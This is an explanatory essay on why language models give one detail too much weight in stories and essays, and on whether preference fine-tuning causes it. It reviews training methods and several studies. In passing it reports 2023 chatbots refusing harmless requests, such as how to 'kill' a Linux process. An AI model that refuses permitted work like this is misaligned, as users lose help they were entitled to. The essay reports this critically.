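# Why language models over-emphasise one element in essays and stories, and whether preference-based fine-tuning causes it

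## What is over-emphasis, and how are the models that show it trained?

Over-emphasis is the tendency of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to give one element of an essay or story more space, repetition or declared importance than its role in the text, or in the user's request, supports. The element can be a sentence, an object, an image, a fact or an idea. For example, a user might ask for a short story about two sisters clearing out their late father's flat and mention, once, that the younger one wears a blue scarf. In the model's story, the scarf stands for everything the sisters never told each other, and every scene ends with someone touching it. The last line is also about the scarf, while the father and the flat are barely mentioned.

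A story can reasonably emphasise one element. In *Standard language and poetic language*, the Czech literary scholar Jan Mukařovský described a poem as a hierarchy of components. He called the highest the dominant, which directs the others and gives readers the standpoint from which to judge them. A scarf could be the dominant of a story, and an ending on it might be exactly right if the sisters had quarrelled over it or the father had knitted it. In the invented story, though, nothing in the plot depends on the scarf, and the user gave it half a clause. Whether a story over-emphasises something is a judgement about proportion, and careful readers may disagree, which probably helps explain why little research measures over-emphasis directly.

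Over-emphasis takes three forms. In the first, declared importance, the model states that a detail matters. For example, an essay on a town's history might call a routine council vote a turning point, though nothing later in the essay follows from the vote. The claim can take up just one sentence, which an editor could delete without changing the rest.

In fixation, which can occur without such a claim, one detail keeps coming back until it takes over the text, as the scarf does. Each mention may look harmless on its own.

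When sentence after sentence is built like a maxim or a clipped closing line, the reader can no longer tell which one carries the argument. Mukařovský argued that foregrounding a component means setting it in front of others, so a work that foregrounded all its components at once would put them back on one level, and readers would pass over them as they do routine language. He was writing about intonation, syntax and word meaning in poetry, so applying his point to sentences in an essay is a small extrapolation.

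The scarf story shows both fixation and declared importance, and real cases will often mix the forms, but each form needs a different kind of evidence. A search for stock phrases can find declared importance. Detecting fixation involves counting how often a detail returns and measuring how much of the text it fills, while detecting constant highlighting requires comparing the sentences of a text with one another. We can therefore infer little about the other two forms from a finding about one.

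### Over-emphasis and mode collapse

Over-emphasis occurs within a single text, so one story is enough to show it. It differs from mode collapse, a loss of variety across a model's answers, which is usually what people have in mind when they complain that AI writing all sounds the same. The overview *Generative AI mode collapse* describes mode collapse as a side effect of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and adds that the loss is visible only across a whole body of outputs, not to someone trying the model casually.

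Over-emphasis and collapse can each occur without the other. If a model writes the story of the two sisters sixteen times and uses the same plot every time, but each version is well proportioned, it has collapsed without over-emphasising anything. A model that writes sixteen quite different stories has not collapsed, but it still over-emphasises if each story gives too much weight to one detail, such as the scarf, a kettle or a crack in the stairs.

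The usual measurements cannot tell these cases apart, because they compare answers with each other and don't measure whether any one story gives an element, such as a scarf, too much room. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled sixteen answers to each prompt from successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have released it at every stage of its training. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took the average distance between answers. On prompts for stories, that distance fell from 0.54 in the untuned model to 0.20 in one of the finished ones, and the effective number of distinct stories among the sixteen fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. Variety of wording rose over the same stretch of training, from 0.23 to 0.80 on the paper's scale, so similarity of stories and similarity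 of wording are separate findings.

Studies of overused words need the same care. Suppose a study found that a model writes "turning point" ten times as often as human authors do. This would be evidence of declared importance only if someone had also checked that the events described were not turning points.

The difference between over-emphasis and mode collapse also matters when looking for causes. Much of the training described below relies on a judge who compares a few answers to one prompt and picks the better. Such a judge has almost no chance of noticing mode collapse, which is a loss of variety across many answers. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, a language model acting as judge preferred the finished Olmo 3 models' stories to the untuned model's more than 97% of the time, even though the finished models' stories resembled each other far more. But a judge can see an over-emphasised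 scarf in a single story. If such stories still win comparisons, the judges either liked the emphasis, did not mind it, or minded it less than the faults of the other answer. An explanation of mode collapse that relies on judges not seeing the loss therefore does not explain over-emphasis.

### The stages of training

Training begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model learns to predict each token of existing text from those before it. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course, says models usually train on between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens from the web, books, code and documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* reports more than 10 trillion for that model, including synthetic text. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to give good answers and does little but continue text. In Lambert's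 example, a base model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, as a web page might.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to answer prompts by training it on example answers. The training works much as it did on web text, making each token of an example more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic account, describing InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner to ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, and the SFT data covered some 13,000 prompts. At this stage the model only learns to imitate, and no answers are marked as bad, so it picks up whatever balance of emphasis the examples have, good or bad.

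Preference-based fine-tuning adds comparison. The name covers any training that uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better, and its best-known variety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues showed their labelers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which they then broke up into pairs. From the pairs they trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number meant to predict how much people would like it. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

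P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The probability that a person picks answer A over answer B to the same prompt is modelled as P = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives A about 73%, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

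The formula is an assumption about how people choose. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it comes from modelling games between players, and that its use for scoring text lacks an obvious justification, particularly when most answers are compared with very few others. People's choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models fitted to some of the labelers predicted the choices of the rest about 70% of the time. Lambert notes that a good part of this feedback now comes from AI systems. A language model that scores or compares answers in a person's place is called an LLM judge.

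In the last step of RLHF the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

x is a prompt and y is the model's answer to it. r(x, y) is the same score r as before, with the prompt now included, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. π is the model in training, treated as the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers, and π₀ is the model it started from, usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀, averaged over the answers that π writes. β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. If training has doubled the probability of an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's score by β times log 2, or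 about 0.07 when β is 0.1.

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from settling on a handful of high-scoring answers. When β is low, even a slight preference among the judges can become a large one in the model's writing. The reward also applies to the answer as a whole, so a high score for a story with the scarf in it doesn't show whether the scarf helped, did harm, or just happened to be in a story with a good plot.

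Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which starts from the same objective but rewrites its best solution so that the language model's probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, serve as the reward. DPO trains directly on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

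Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model to pass a program's checks instead of using preferences. The program might compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the correct answer, or run tests on code. Lambert reports that developers have been moving more of their computing power to this stage. No program can check whether a scarf deserves the last line of a story, so RLVR does not directly reward or punish over-emphasis. It may still affect prose indirectly. Karouzos and colleagues found that it made the wording of Olmo 3's answers more uniform on nearly all their tasks, though this finding, too, is about variety across answers.

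Training recipes vary between models. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the order given here, with some further training on selected and longer texts before SFT. Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and then a final alignment stage, according to the list of its released versions in *Represented but misread* (2026). "After preference training" can therefore mean different things for different models. Much less is public about commercial systems. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the training corpus, which confirms that the company uses such data, but it doesn't describe the effect on style. Tracking how a habit develops from one training stage to the next therefore requires open models.

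### What "preference-based fine-tuning causes it" would have to mean

The claim that preference-based fine-tuning causes over-emphasis can mean three things, and people who argue over it do not always mean the same one. Suppose a model writes stories from a hundred prompts, each with one passing detail like the scarf, and readers mark every story in which that detail dominates. If they mark almost no stories before fine-tuning and forty after it, fine-tuning created the tendency. If the count rises from twenty to forty, fine-tuning strengthened an existing tendency. If the count is forty both before and after, fine-tuning failed to remove a tendency that came from earlier training.

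If preference-based fine-tuning fails to remove over-emphasis, it is a cause only in a weak sense, as an editor causes a misprint by missing it. The failure still matters somewhat in practice, because this is the stage at which somebody compares whole answers and could mark down an overdone one. A developer who wants to remove the habit might well begin there, even if it came from somewhere else.

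A rise in the count would not show whether the method or the judgements used in it were the cause. Lambert makes this point in *Over Optimization* about chatbots that refused harmless requests in 2023, such as how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Users blamed RLHF, which Lambert considers inaccurate because the developers' guidelines for their data had helped set the balance between caution and usefulness. The same could hold for over-emphasis. If judges reward grand closing lines, an algorithm that follows their judgements faithfully will produce them, but the same algorithm would produce something else if the judges had different preferences.

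Karouzos and colleagues measured mode collapse, rather than over-emphasis, in two versions of Olmo 3 that went through the same sequence of training methods on different data. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and only 4% at DPO, while the conversational version lost 38% at SFT and 23% at DPO. Someone who studied only the conversational version would have blamed DPO for much more of the loss. The comparison is imperfect because the conversational version started its SFT from the other version's SFT model, but it is still a reason to be wary of judging a method from a single model.

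A base model does not follow requests, so a researcher comparing it with an assistant has to disguise the prompt as the beginning of a document. Some of the difference between their stories will come from that change of task. Comparing the SFT model with the preference-tuned one avoids this problem. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, does this informally for three open models on sixteen prompts. Before DPO, the answers tend to be a single block of prose; afterwards, they keep the same facts but put a definition first and add headers and numbered lists. Headers are a form of emphasis, so preference tuning can clearly change how a text distributes emphasis, but the comparison does not address whether the new emphasis is out of proportion.

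Olmo 3's SFT answers were largely written by other models, including GPT-4 for the conversational version, and those models had already been through preference training. *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that even models without RLHF pick up ChatGPT's style, because so much of its output is now online and in other developers' data. If the same is true of over-emphasis, a model could show the habit before its own preference stage because it was trained on text from preference-tuned models. Testing that model before and after its preference stage would then wrongly suggest that preference-based fine-tuning doesn't cause the habit. To rule this out, a researcher would need a base model and SFT examples free of text from preference-tuned models.

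## How well is the pattern documented in essays and stories?

The example of the two sisters and the scarf is invented. Real cases are easier to find for some forms of over-emphasis than for others. Wikipedia's editors have collected many examples of declared importance but have not counted how common they are. A comparison of more than 60,000 stories covers over-explained themes, which are similar to fixation but not the same. The evidence for constant highlighting is little more than a close reading of a few stories and some indirect measurements. None of this work measures how much of a text a single detail takes up.

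### Declared importance

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep an advice page, *Signs of AI writing*, to help one another spot undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia. Its entry "Undue emphasis on significance, legacy, and broader trends" describes a habit of adding statements about how some arbitrary aspect of a subject represents or contributes to something larger. The entry lists phrases to watch for, such as "setting the stage for", "key turning point" and "indelible mark".

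The entry's first example comes from a September 2024 revision of the article on the Statistical Institute of Catalonia. The revision calls the institute's founding in 1989 "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain", then describes it as a significant shift towards regional statistical independence and part of a broader movement to decentralise government. A pivotal moment for Spain as a whole should have changed something elsewhere in the country, but the passage the editors quote mentions no such change. The founding probably did matter to people who needed figures about Catalonia.

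Some of the other examples are harder to defend. An article on Bacnotan, in the Philippines, says that the place's name took a Spanish spelling in the colonial period and that this etymology highlights "the enduring legacy of the community's resistance" and the power of unity. It is hard to see how a colonial respelling could show either. A draft about the Goebel Goe II, an early aircraft engine, says that the engine "saw only limited application" and then places it in the broader history of aviation engineering. The editors report a recurring pattern in which the text describes a subject as minor and then explains its importance. A model-written article on a fish from Lake Malawi says that nobody has assessed the species' conservation status, then discusses overfishing, pollution and habitat destruction. It both claims too much about conservation and gives the topic too much space, with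 several sentences on it despite having no information about it.

These examples show that declared importance occurs, but not how often. Editors selected them while looking for AI text, and the entry gives no rate for models or for people. According to the page itself, it is not Wikipedia policy, the wider community has not reviewed it, and many features of AI writing also appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. An encyclopedia is also an unusually strict setting. An essayist may have good reason to tell readers why a fact matters, so a sentence that an editor would rightly delete from an encyclopedia article might be acceptable in an essay.

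The habit may also be changing. The editors' October 2026 list of the most common signs in newly generated text does not include undue emphasis on significance. It includes chatbot formatting code, generated edit summaries, disclaimers about sources, vague statements of connection, and canned emphasis on attribution and media coverage. The last of these resembles declared importance, because a draft about a person lists the outlets that have featured her, and what kind of outlets they are, as proof that she is worth an article. The same page also reports that in mid-2026 models often remarked on the importance of some distinction or nuance. So the Catalan passage is good evidence about the models of 2024, but current models may declare importance in other words.

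### Over-explained themes and fixation

A narrator can declare what is important by telling readers what the story has been about. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026), in *StoryScope*, measured this and several hundred other narrative choices. They took 10,272 short stories by human authors from Books3, a large collection of digitised books, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a prompt that could have produced each one. They gave the prompts to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. After a few refusals, they had 61,608 stories, including the human originals, averaging about 4,750 words.

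To choose what to compare, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, reduce 600 of the stories to structured outlines, compare the six versions written for each prompt, and propose questions with fixed answers. One question is how explicitly a story states its themes or morals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing duplicates left 304 questions, which the researchers call features. Gemini 3 Flash then answered them for every story in the corpus without being told who wrote each one. The features below are among the 30 that most reliably separated human from model stories, and the model figures are averages across all five models.

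| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| How explicitly the story states its themes or morals (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.94 |
| Weight given to moral or philosophical questions (1–5) | 3.26 | 3.68 |
| How far subplots and flourishes serve one theme (1–5) | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 34% | 59% |
| How far the setting mirrors characters' inner states (1–5) | 3.58 | 4.07 |
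| Emotion conveyed mainly through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Emotion mainly named outright | 29% | 8% |

The first five rows all concern theme, and in each of them the models' stories either state the theme more explicitly than human stories do or are organised more closely around it. Russell and colleagues call this over-determination. Their example is a story about a grieving character that ends with the narrator stating the lesson the character has learned. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but human authors often do this too. More than half of their stories have a narrator who comments on the theme, so the models differ in how often they do it. Emotion is an exception, since human authors name feelings directly more often than models do.

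Of the 30 features in StoryScope, the closest to fixation is how far subplots and flourishes serve one theme. The gap between model and human stories on this feature is small, partly because human stories already score 4.41 out of 5. That high score fits Mukařovský's account of the dominant, since a well-made story usually subordinates its parts to something. A story in which the scarf, the kettle and the crack in the stairs all bear on the sisters' grief would score highly without fixating on any of them, but a story that returned to the scarf in every paragraph would probably score just as highly. None of the features counts how often a particular detail recurs, so StoryScope is evidence about over-explained themes and only suggestive about fixation. Russell and colleagues also found that 79% of the models' stories had no subplots, against 57% of the human ones. Following a single thread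 may give a model more room to keep returning to one object, but that is a guess.

One reason to treat the sizes of these gaps as rough is that the prompts may have contributed to them. Russell and colleagues asked for prompts that preserved each story's characters, setting and "thematic direction". The models were therefore given the theme in advance, while the human writers had no such prompt to follow. Some of the over-explanation could come from models stating the theme because the prompt included it. A test with prompts that mention no theme would help separate this effect from the models' own tendency to over-explain.

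The human stories also come from published anthologies, which sets a high standard. Amateur writers might explain their themes more than professionals do, in which case the gap between models and ordinary people would be narrower. The human stories were longer too, averaging about 6,400 words against around 3,000 for Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, and a shorter story has less room for a subplot. To check whether length explained their results, Russell and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human from model stories using the 257 features that do not depend on style. Its macro-F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 93.2 out of 100 both before and after they matched the stories for length. This check covers the features together, so length could still explain part of the gap in any single row of the table. Finally, a feature had to show a clear gap to get into the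 group of 30, so the typical difference across all 304 is presumably smaller.

Russell and colleagues included a feature in the group only if the five models gave similar results on it, so over-explained themes are unlikely to be a quirk of one company's product. The traits they assign to individual models look less settled. The abstract quoted in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* says that GPT relies heavily on dream sequences, while another version says that GPT uses gossip to move the plot. Both versions have the same sentence about over-explained themes.

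Russell and colleagues also had Gemini rewrite passages containing clichés, purple prose, redundant exposition and similar faults in 278 of its own stories. The classifier's score fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. The rewriting left most of the narrative differences in place, which suggests that the choices behind an over-explained theme are largely separate from how well individual sentences are written.

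### Constant highlighting

The blogger nostalgebraist described something close to constant highlighting in *hydrogen jukeboxes*, a March 2025 Tumblr essay about fiction by language models. The essay picks out phrases that pair an abstract noun with a concrete one, such as "a drawer full of apologies" (an invented example). Such a phrase can be effective once, but it loses its force when every sentence has one. A Hemingway pastiche was an exception, which suggests that a model may drop the habit when the requested style doesn't suit it. The essay draws on very few samples, so it is more useful as a description of the pattern than as evidence of how common it is.

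StoryScope adds a little quantitative evidence. Models' stories scored 3.93 out of 5 for the density of sensory description, compared with 3.66 for human stories. Smell was a prominent sense in 82% of the models' stories and 57% of the human ones. In an example from Russell and colleagues, a human author might write that a character felt afraid, while a model gives her a tightening chest and a cold sweat and dims the lamplight around her. Three images are too many for a passing moment of fear but may be exactly right for the climax, and the density score would be the same in either case.

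Another approach is to ask models what they would put into a story. For *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 story instructions of 15 to 20 words each, with 50 each on event, style, character and setting. In the main version of the experiment, six models saw all 200 in random order, without the category labels, and each picked 20. They chose style instructions 1.67 times as often as event instructions, and character instructions 1.10 times as often. Setting did not differ reliably from event. These ratios mean roughly seven style and four event instructions in every 20 picks, compared with about five of each if the models had chosen at random.

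Among style instructions, the models chose those about tone and mood 88% more often than those about narrative perspective, and they rarely chose instructions to imitate a particular author. All the models preferred style instructions, whether Jung and colleagues asked for high quality or for creativity. The preference was strongest in GPT-4.1, which picked style instructions 64% more often than Gemini did.

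Jung and colleagues chose this design because a finished story reflects both a model's preferences and its abilities. A story with a thin plot and a thick atmosphere might result from a preference for atmosphere or from a failed attempt at a plot. Having models select instructions rules out the second explanation, but it doesn't show whether they over-emphasise an element when they write. A model might choose an instruction about mood and then carry it out with restraint, or choose none and still end each paragraph on a striking image. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier studies found a mismatch between models' self-reports and their later behaviour, although others found that preferences stay consistent within a single domain.

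Style is a broad category, so a preference for it is not necessarily a preference for emphasis. A melancholy tone doesn't require any sentence to stand out, and a tone can also be plain. The experiment tested only models, so there is no human figure to compare with 1.67, and novelists given the same list might well have picked style too. The result is consistent with constant highlighting, since a model that favours style over events could easily decorate sentences that don't need it, but it is equally consistent with carefully styled stories that don't have this fault.

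### What models do to essays

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's essays and peer reviews change when models write or revise them. The study did not measure over-emphasis, but its results concern which parts of an argument end up prominent.

In the first study, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who let the model write much of the text than among those who worked alone. This looks more like the opposite of over-emphasis, because a neutral essay gives neither side much weight. The comparison is also weaker than in a normal randomised trial. Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have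 used it more.

The second study by Abdulhai and colleagues, which is closer to the subject, used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert commented on each essay, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction, ranging from a general revision to correcting the grammar without changing the content. This let them compare the models' revisions of each draft with the student's own.

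One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When Claude Haiku edited the grammar, it removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supports the conclusion. It also added an ending about introducing the cars efficiently in order to "truly reap their advantages". The edited passage therefore ends on the advantages, which the student had just argued were insufficient. Nobody requested this change of emphasis, though a single closing phrase is a mild case.

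Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the meaning of the drafts across all the essays, using the same kind of method that Karouzos and colleagues used on Olmo 3. The students' own revisions shifted the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in one direction. The shift was still noticeable when the models were told to correct only the grammar or make only minimal edits. Under the minimal-edit instruction, the models increased adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models raised the density of words with positive associations by 37–54% and of words with negative associations by 24–38%.

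Constant highlighting would produce roughly this increase in adjectives and emotional words, but so would ordinary padding, and a count over the whole essay cannot show whether the additions fell on one claim or were spread evenly. In the grammar-only condition, the models saw the expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so some changes of content may have been attempts to follow the advice. This cannot fully explain the models' heavier editing, because emotional language shifted even more when they received no comments.

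The third study looked at professional writing. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and chose papers that had one review by a person and one by a model, according to Pangram, a commercial AI detector. They then had GPT-4o list the strengths and weaknesses that each review named. Human reviewers were 32% more likely to mention clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness, and 32% more likely to comment on a paper's relevance. Models were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. The models' reviews also gave slightly higher scores, with an average of 4.43 against 4.13. (The paper's abstract describes this as a full point, but the averages differ by 0.3.)

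Both reviews in a pair cover the same paper, so differences between papers cannot explain the different priorities. But this does not establish that the models over-emphasise reproducibility, because human reviewers might be neglecting it. Counting the reviews that mention a criterion also does not measure how much space each review gives it.

### A simple measure of over-emphasis

Measuring over-emphasis more directly would mean choosing one element and counting. Let m be the number of sentences in the model's text that mention or interpret the element, and M the total number of sentences. Let h and H be the same two numbers for human texts written to the same prompt. Then

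over-emphasis ratio = (m / M) ÷ (h / H)

A ratio of 1 means that the element takes up the same share of the model's text as of people's text. In an invented example, 14 of the 40 sentences in the model's story about the two sisters mention the scarf or say what it stands for, compared with 3 of the 40 sentences in a human story written to the same prompt. The shares are 35% and 7.5%, so the ratio is about 4.7.

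One human story is a poor standard because a small change in its count changes the ratio a lot. The ratio would be 7 if the human writer had mentioned the scarf twice and 3.5 if she had mentioned it four times. If she had left the scarf out, as she reasonably might since the prompt gave it only half a clause, the ratio would be undefined. Pooling several human stories is safer. Ten of them might contain 400 sentences, 30 of them about the scarf, which again gives 7.5%.

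The spread among the ten human writers also matters. If each used three sentences on the scarf, the model's 14 is far outside the human range. But if most barely mentioned it and one used 12, the model's count is close to that of one writer in ten, and the same ratio of 4.7 is much less striking.

The person counting should also choose the element before reading the model's story. Almost any story repeats one detail more than the others, so a reader who picks that detail from the model's story and then counts it in the human stories will nearly always find a high ratio, even if the human stories emphasise other details. The scarf avoids this problem because it comes from the prompt. If there is no obvious candidate in the prompt, one could instead take the most repeated detail in each text, human or model, and compare those shares.

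The measure is designed to detect fixation and works poorly for the other two forms, declared importance and constant highlighting. It misses declared importance because an essay that calls a council vote a turning point in one sentence out of 40 gets the same share as an essay that merely records the vote. It misses constant highlighting because there is no single element to count. It also ignores position. A scarf in the last line of a story carries more emphasis than a scarf in the middle of a list, but each adds one sentence to the count. Someone still has to read the story to judge whether the emphasis is earned, because the ratio doesn't measure that.

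Counting also requires some judgement. A sentence about "the blue thing on the hook", or about what the sisters never said to each other, may or may not be about the scarf, so two people should count independently to see whether they agree. The most laborious requirement is a set of human texts written to the same prompts. StoryScope has one human story and stories from five models for each prompt. Russell and colleagues have released the prompts and the models' stories, but copyright prevents them from releasing the human stories, so other researchers would need to collect those again.

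### Do readers see it only where they suspect it?

The examples gathered so far may partly reflect what readers expected to find. Someone who has learned that models write about pivotal moments will notice one in a text they believe a model wrote, and may read past the same phrase in a newspaper. Wikipedia's editors were looking for AI text when they made their collection, and nostalgebraist was writing about stories already known to be by models. Human writers often do the same things. In StoryScope's figures, 52% of human stories and 77% of models' stories have a narrator who comments on the theme. In a collection with equal numbers of each, only about 60% of the stories with such comments would be by models.

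If suspicion were the whole explanation, the difference should disappear when the judge doesn't know who wrote each story. It remained in StoryScope, which hid the labels from the model that assigned the features. This only partly answers the objection, because a language model may recognise another model's prose without a label, and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the five models under study. Russell and colleagues checked its answers against those of two people on 240 items from 12 stories. It agreed with them somewhat better than they agreed with each other (0.84 against 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is reassuring about its accuracy, although 12 stories is a small sample.

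Russell is an intern at Pangram, 404 Media reports, and the company gave the project credits for OpenRouter, a service that provides access to language models. Pangram sells AI detection, so it has an interest in AI text being distinctive. But Russell and colleagues have published their code and the feature values for each story, so others can repeat the analysis.

Tests on human readers give mixed results. Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* summarises several from 2025. In one, people did no better than chance at telling AI text from human text. In another, which used German theses, they recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. In a third, again with Russell as first author, people who seldom used language models did only slightly better than chance, whereas a group of expert annotators identified 90% of the AI texts and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI. Experts with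 a false-alarm rate that low are responding to something in the text, but most readers would evidently not notice the differences between human and AI writing unprompted.

These tests measured whether readers could identify the author, which they may do from vocabulary or punctuation without considering proportion. To test over-emphasis, a researcher could give readers unlabelled stories by people and by models, written to the same prompts, and ask them to mark any detail that gets too much space. Some readers could then see the same stories with false labels. If they marked a detail in a human story more often when the story was labelled as a model's, the size of the increase would show how much of the complaint comes from suspicion.

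## Does the same thing happen when the text is tied to images?

Readers of the story about the two sisters can judge how much the scarf matters only from the text. If a model describes a photograph of the sisters, researchers can compare its description with the picture and with what people write about it. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, weigh the contents of a picture differently from people. But the best-documented bias favours large, central objects rather than small details like the scarf. There is less evidence on stories written around pictures and on image prompts, and most of it concerns habits related to over-emphasis.

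### Descriptions

To find out which objects a description depends on, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, removed objects from photographs one at a time. They used 307 photographs and 1,306 edited copies, each with one object missing. Nineteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described every version in one sentence. So did 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene. The score for an object is

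importance = 1 − average similarity between descriptions with and without the object

If the descriptions hardly change when a lamp disappears, the lamp has a low score.

When Wen and colleagues split the human descriptions into two groups, the groups agreed on the most important object in 73% of scenes, while the models agreed with people in 57–65%. Compared with people's descriptions, the models' depended more on whether objects were large, central or high in contrast, and less on whether a person was present. The models that relied most on size also tended to agree least with people about the most important object.

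One photograph shows a fishing rod and a large white bird. Removing the rod changed how people saw the scene more than removing anything else, because what had looked like fishing equipment now looked like rubbish. None of the 19 models' descriptions depended most on the rod. The models' emphasis is misplaced here too, but in nearly the opposite way to the scarf story, which gives a small detail too much weight.

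The score also measures an object's influence, which is not the same as how much space it gets or how important it is said to be. A low score doesn't always mean that a model ignored the object, because some models inferred from other clues that the scene was about fishing, or described an object that was no longer there. Everyone was also told to write a single sentence and leave out objects that don't help explain the scene, which left little room to dwell on anything.

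Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 200 images, half of them film frames showing complicated social situations. The five newest models described the film frames about as accurately as the best human descriptions. They made almost no errors of most kinds, but they still occasionally relied on different parts of the image than people did. The test for this was coarse because it covered a third of the picture at a time, in three positions, so each comparison with people rests on three data points.

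Two of the paper's examples look more like over-emphasis. For one picture, people wrote that a large wave was throwing a man off his surfboard. A 2024 GPT model, given the same instruction to leave out unhelpful objects, described a surfer "in brightly colored shorts" who was still manoeuvring his board. For a picture of a boy getting an injection from a nurse, a 2017 captioning model produced "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." Both captions mention clothing but miss the main event. These are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

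*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures with one obvious oddity, such as a large circle in a grid of small ones. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored only 47.6%, so we also can't say that models simply favour whatever stands out.

Researchers have largely not tested whether models add mood or meaning that a picture doesn't show. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Murlidaran and Eckstein scored this. A model that describes an empty chair plainly in one sentence might still describe it as a symbol of loss when asked for a paragraph.

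### Stories written around pictures

Studies of visual storytelling compare human and model stories about the same pictures, but they measure qualities other than over-emphasis. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that Ilinykh and colleagues compared human stories with those of five models, using sequences of film images. The human stories had the highest combined score for coherence, which partly reflects whether characters persist through the story. The models came close to people on some components of the score but not on others. It is hard to know how over-emphasis would affect such a score, since a story that returned to the scarf in every paragraph might even look more coherent because its topic would hardly change.

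Repetition is a little closer to fixation. In *Re:Verse* (2025), small vision-language models wrote stories from manga pages. The ratio of different words to total words was between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.82 for human stories, so the best model almost matched people. But the models' stories were also shorter, and short texts usually score higher on this kind of ratio, so the models may have repeated themselves more than the figures suggest. The ratio also doesn't show what they repeated.

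*Not (yet) the whole story* (2024) measured how far models' stories were from human ones in coherence, repetition and grounding (how well the text matches the pictures). According to its subtitle, evaluating such stories takes more than these three measures. Over-emphasis shows why, because when a scarf is in the picture, the fifth mention of it is as well grounded as the first.

Visual storytelling would suit the ratio proposed earlier for measuring over-emphasis, because researchers could take the element to count from the pictures.

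### Image prompts

An image generator has to draw details that a writer can mention in passing. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), a study of how people revise prompts for the image generator Midjourney, makes a similar point with the example of a child's shoes, whose colour a description can leave out but a picture must show. In a picture generated from the prompt "two sisters clear out their late father's flat, one wearing a blue scarf", the scarf can become prominent because it is easy to draw, while the father's death, which is more important, may leave no visible trace.

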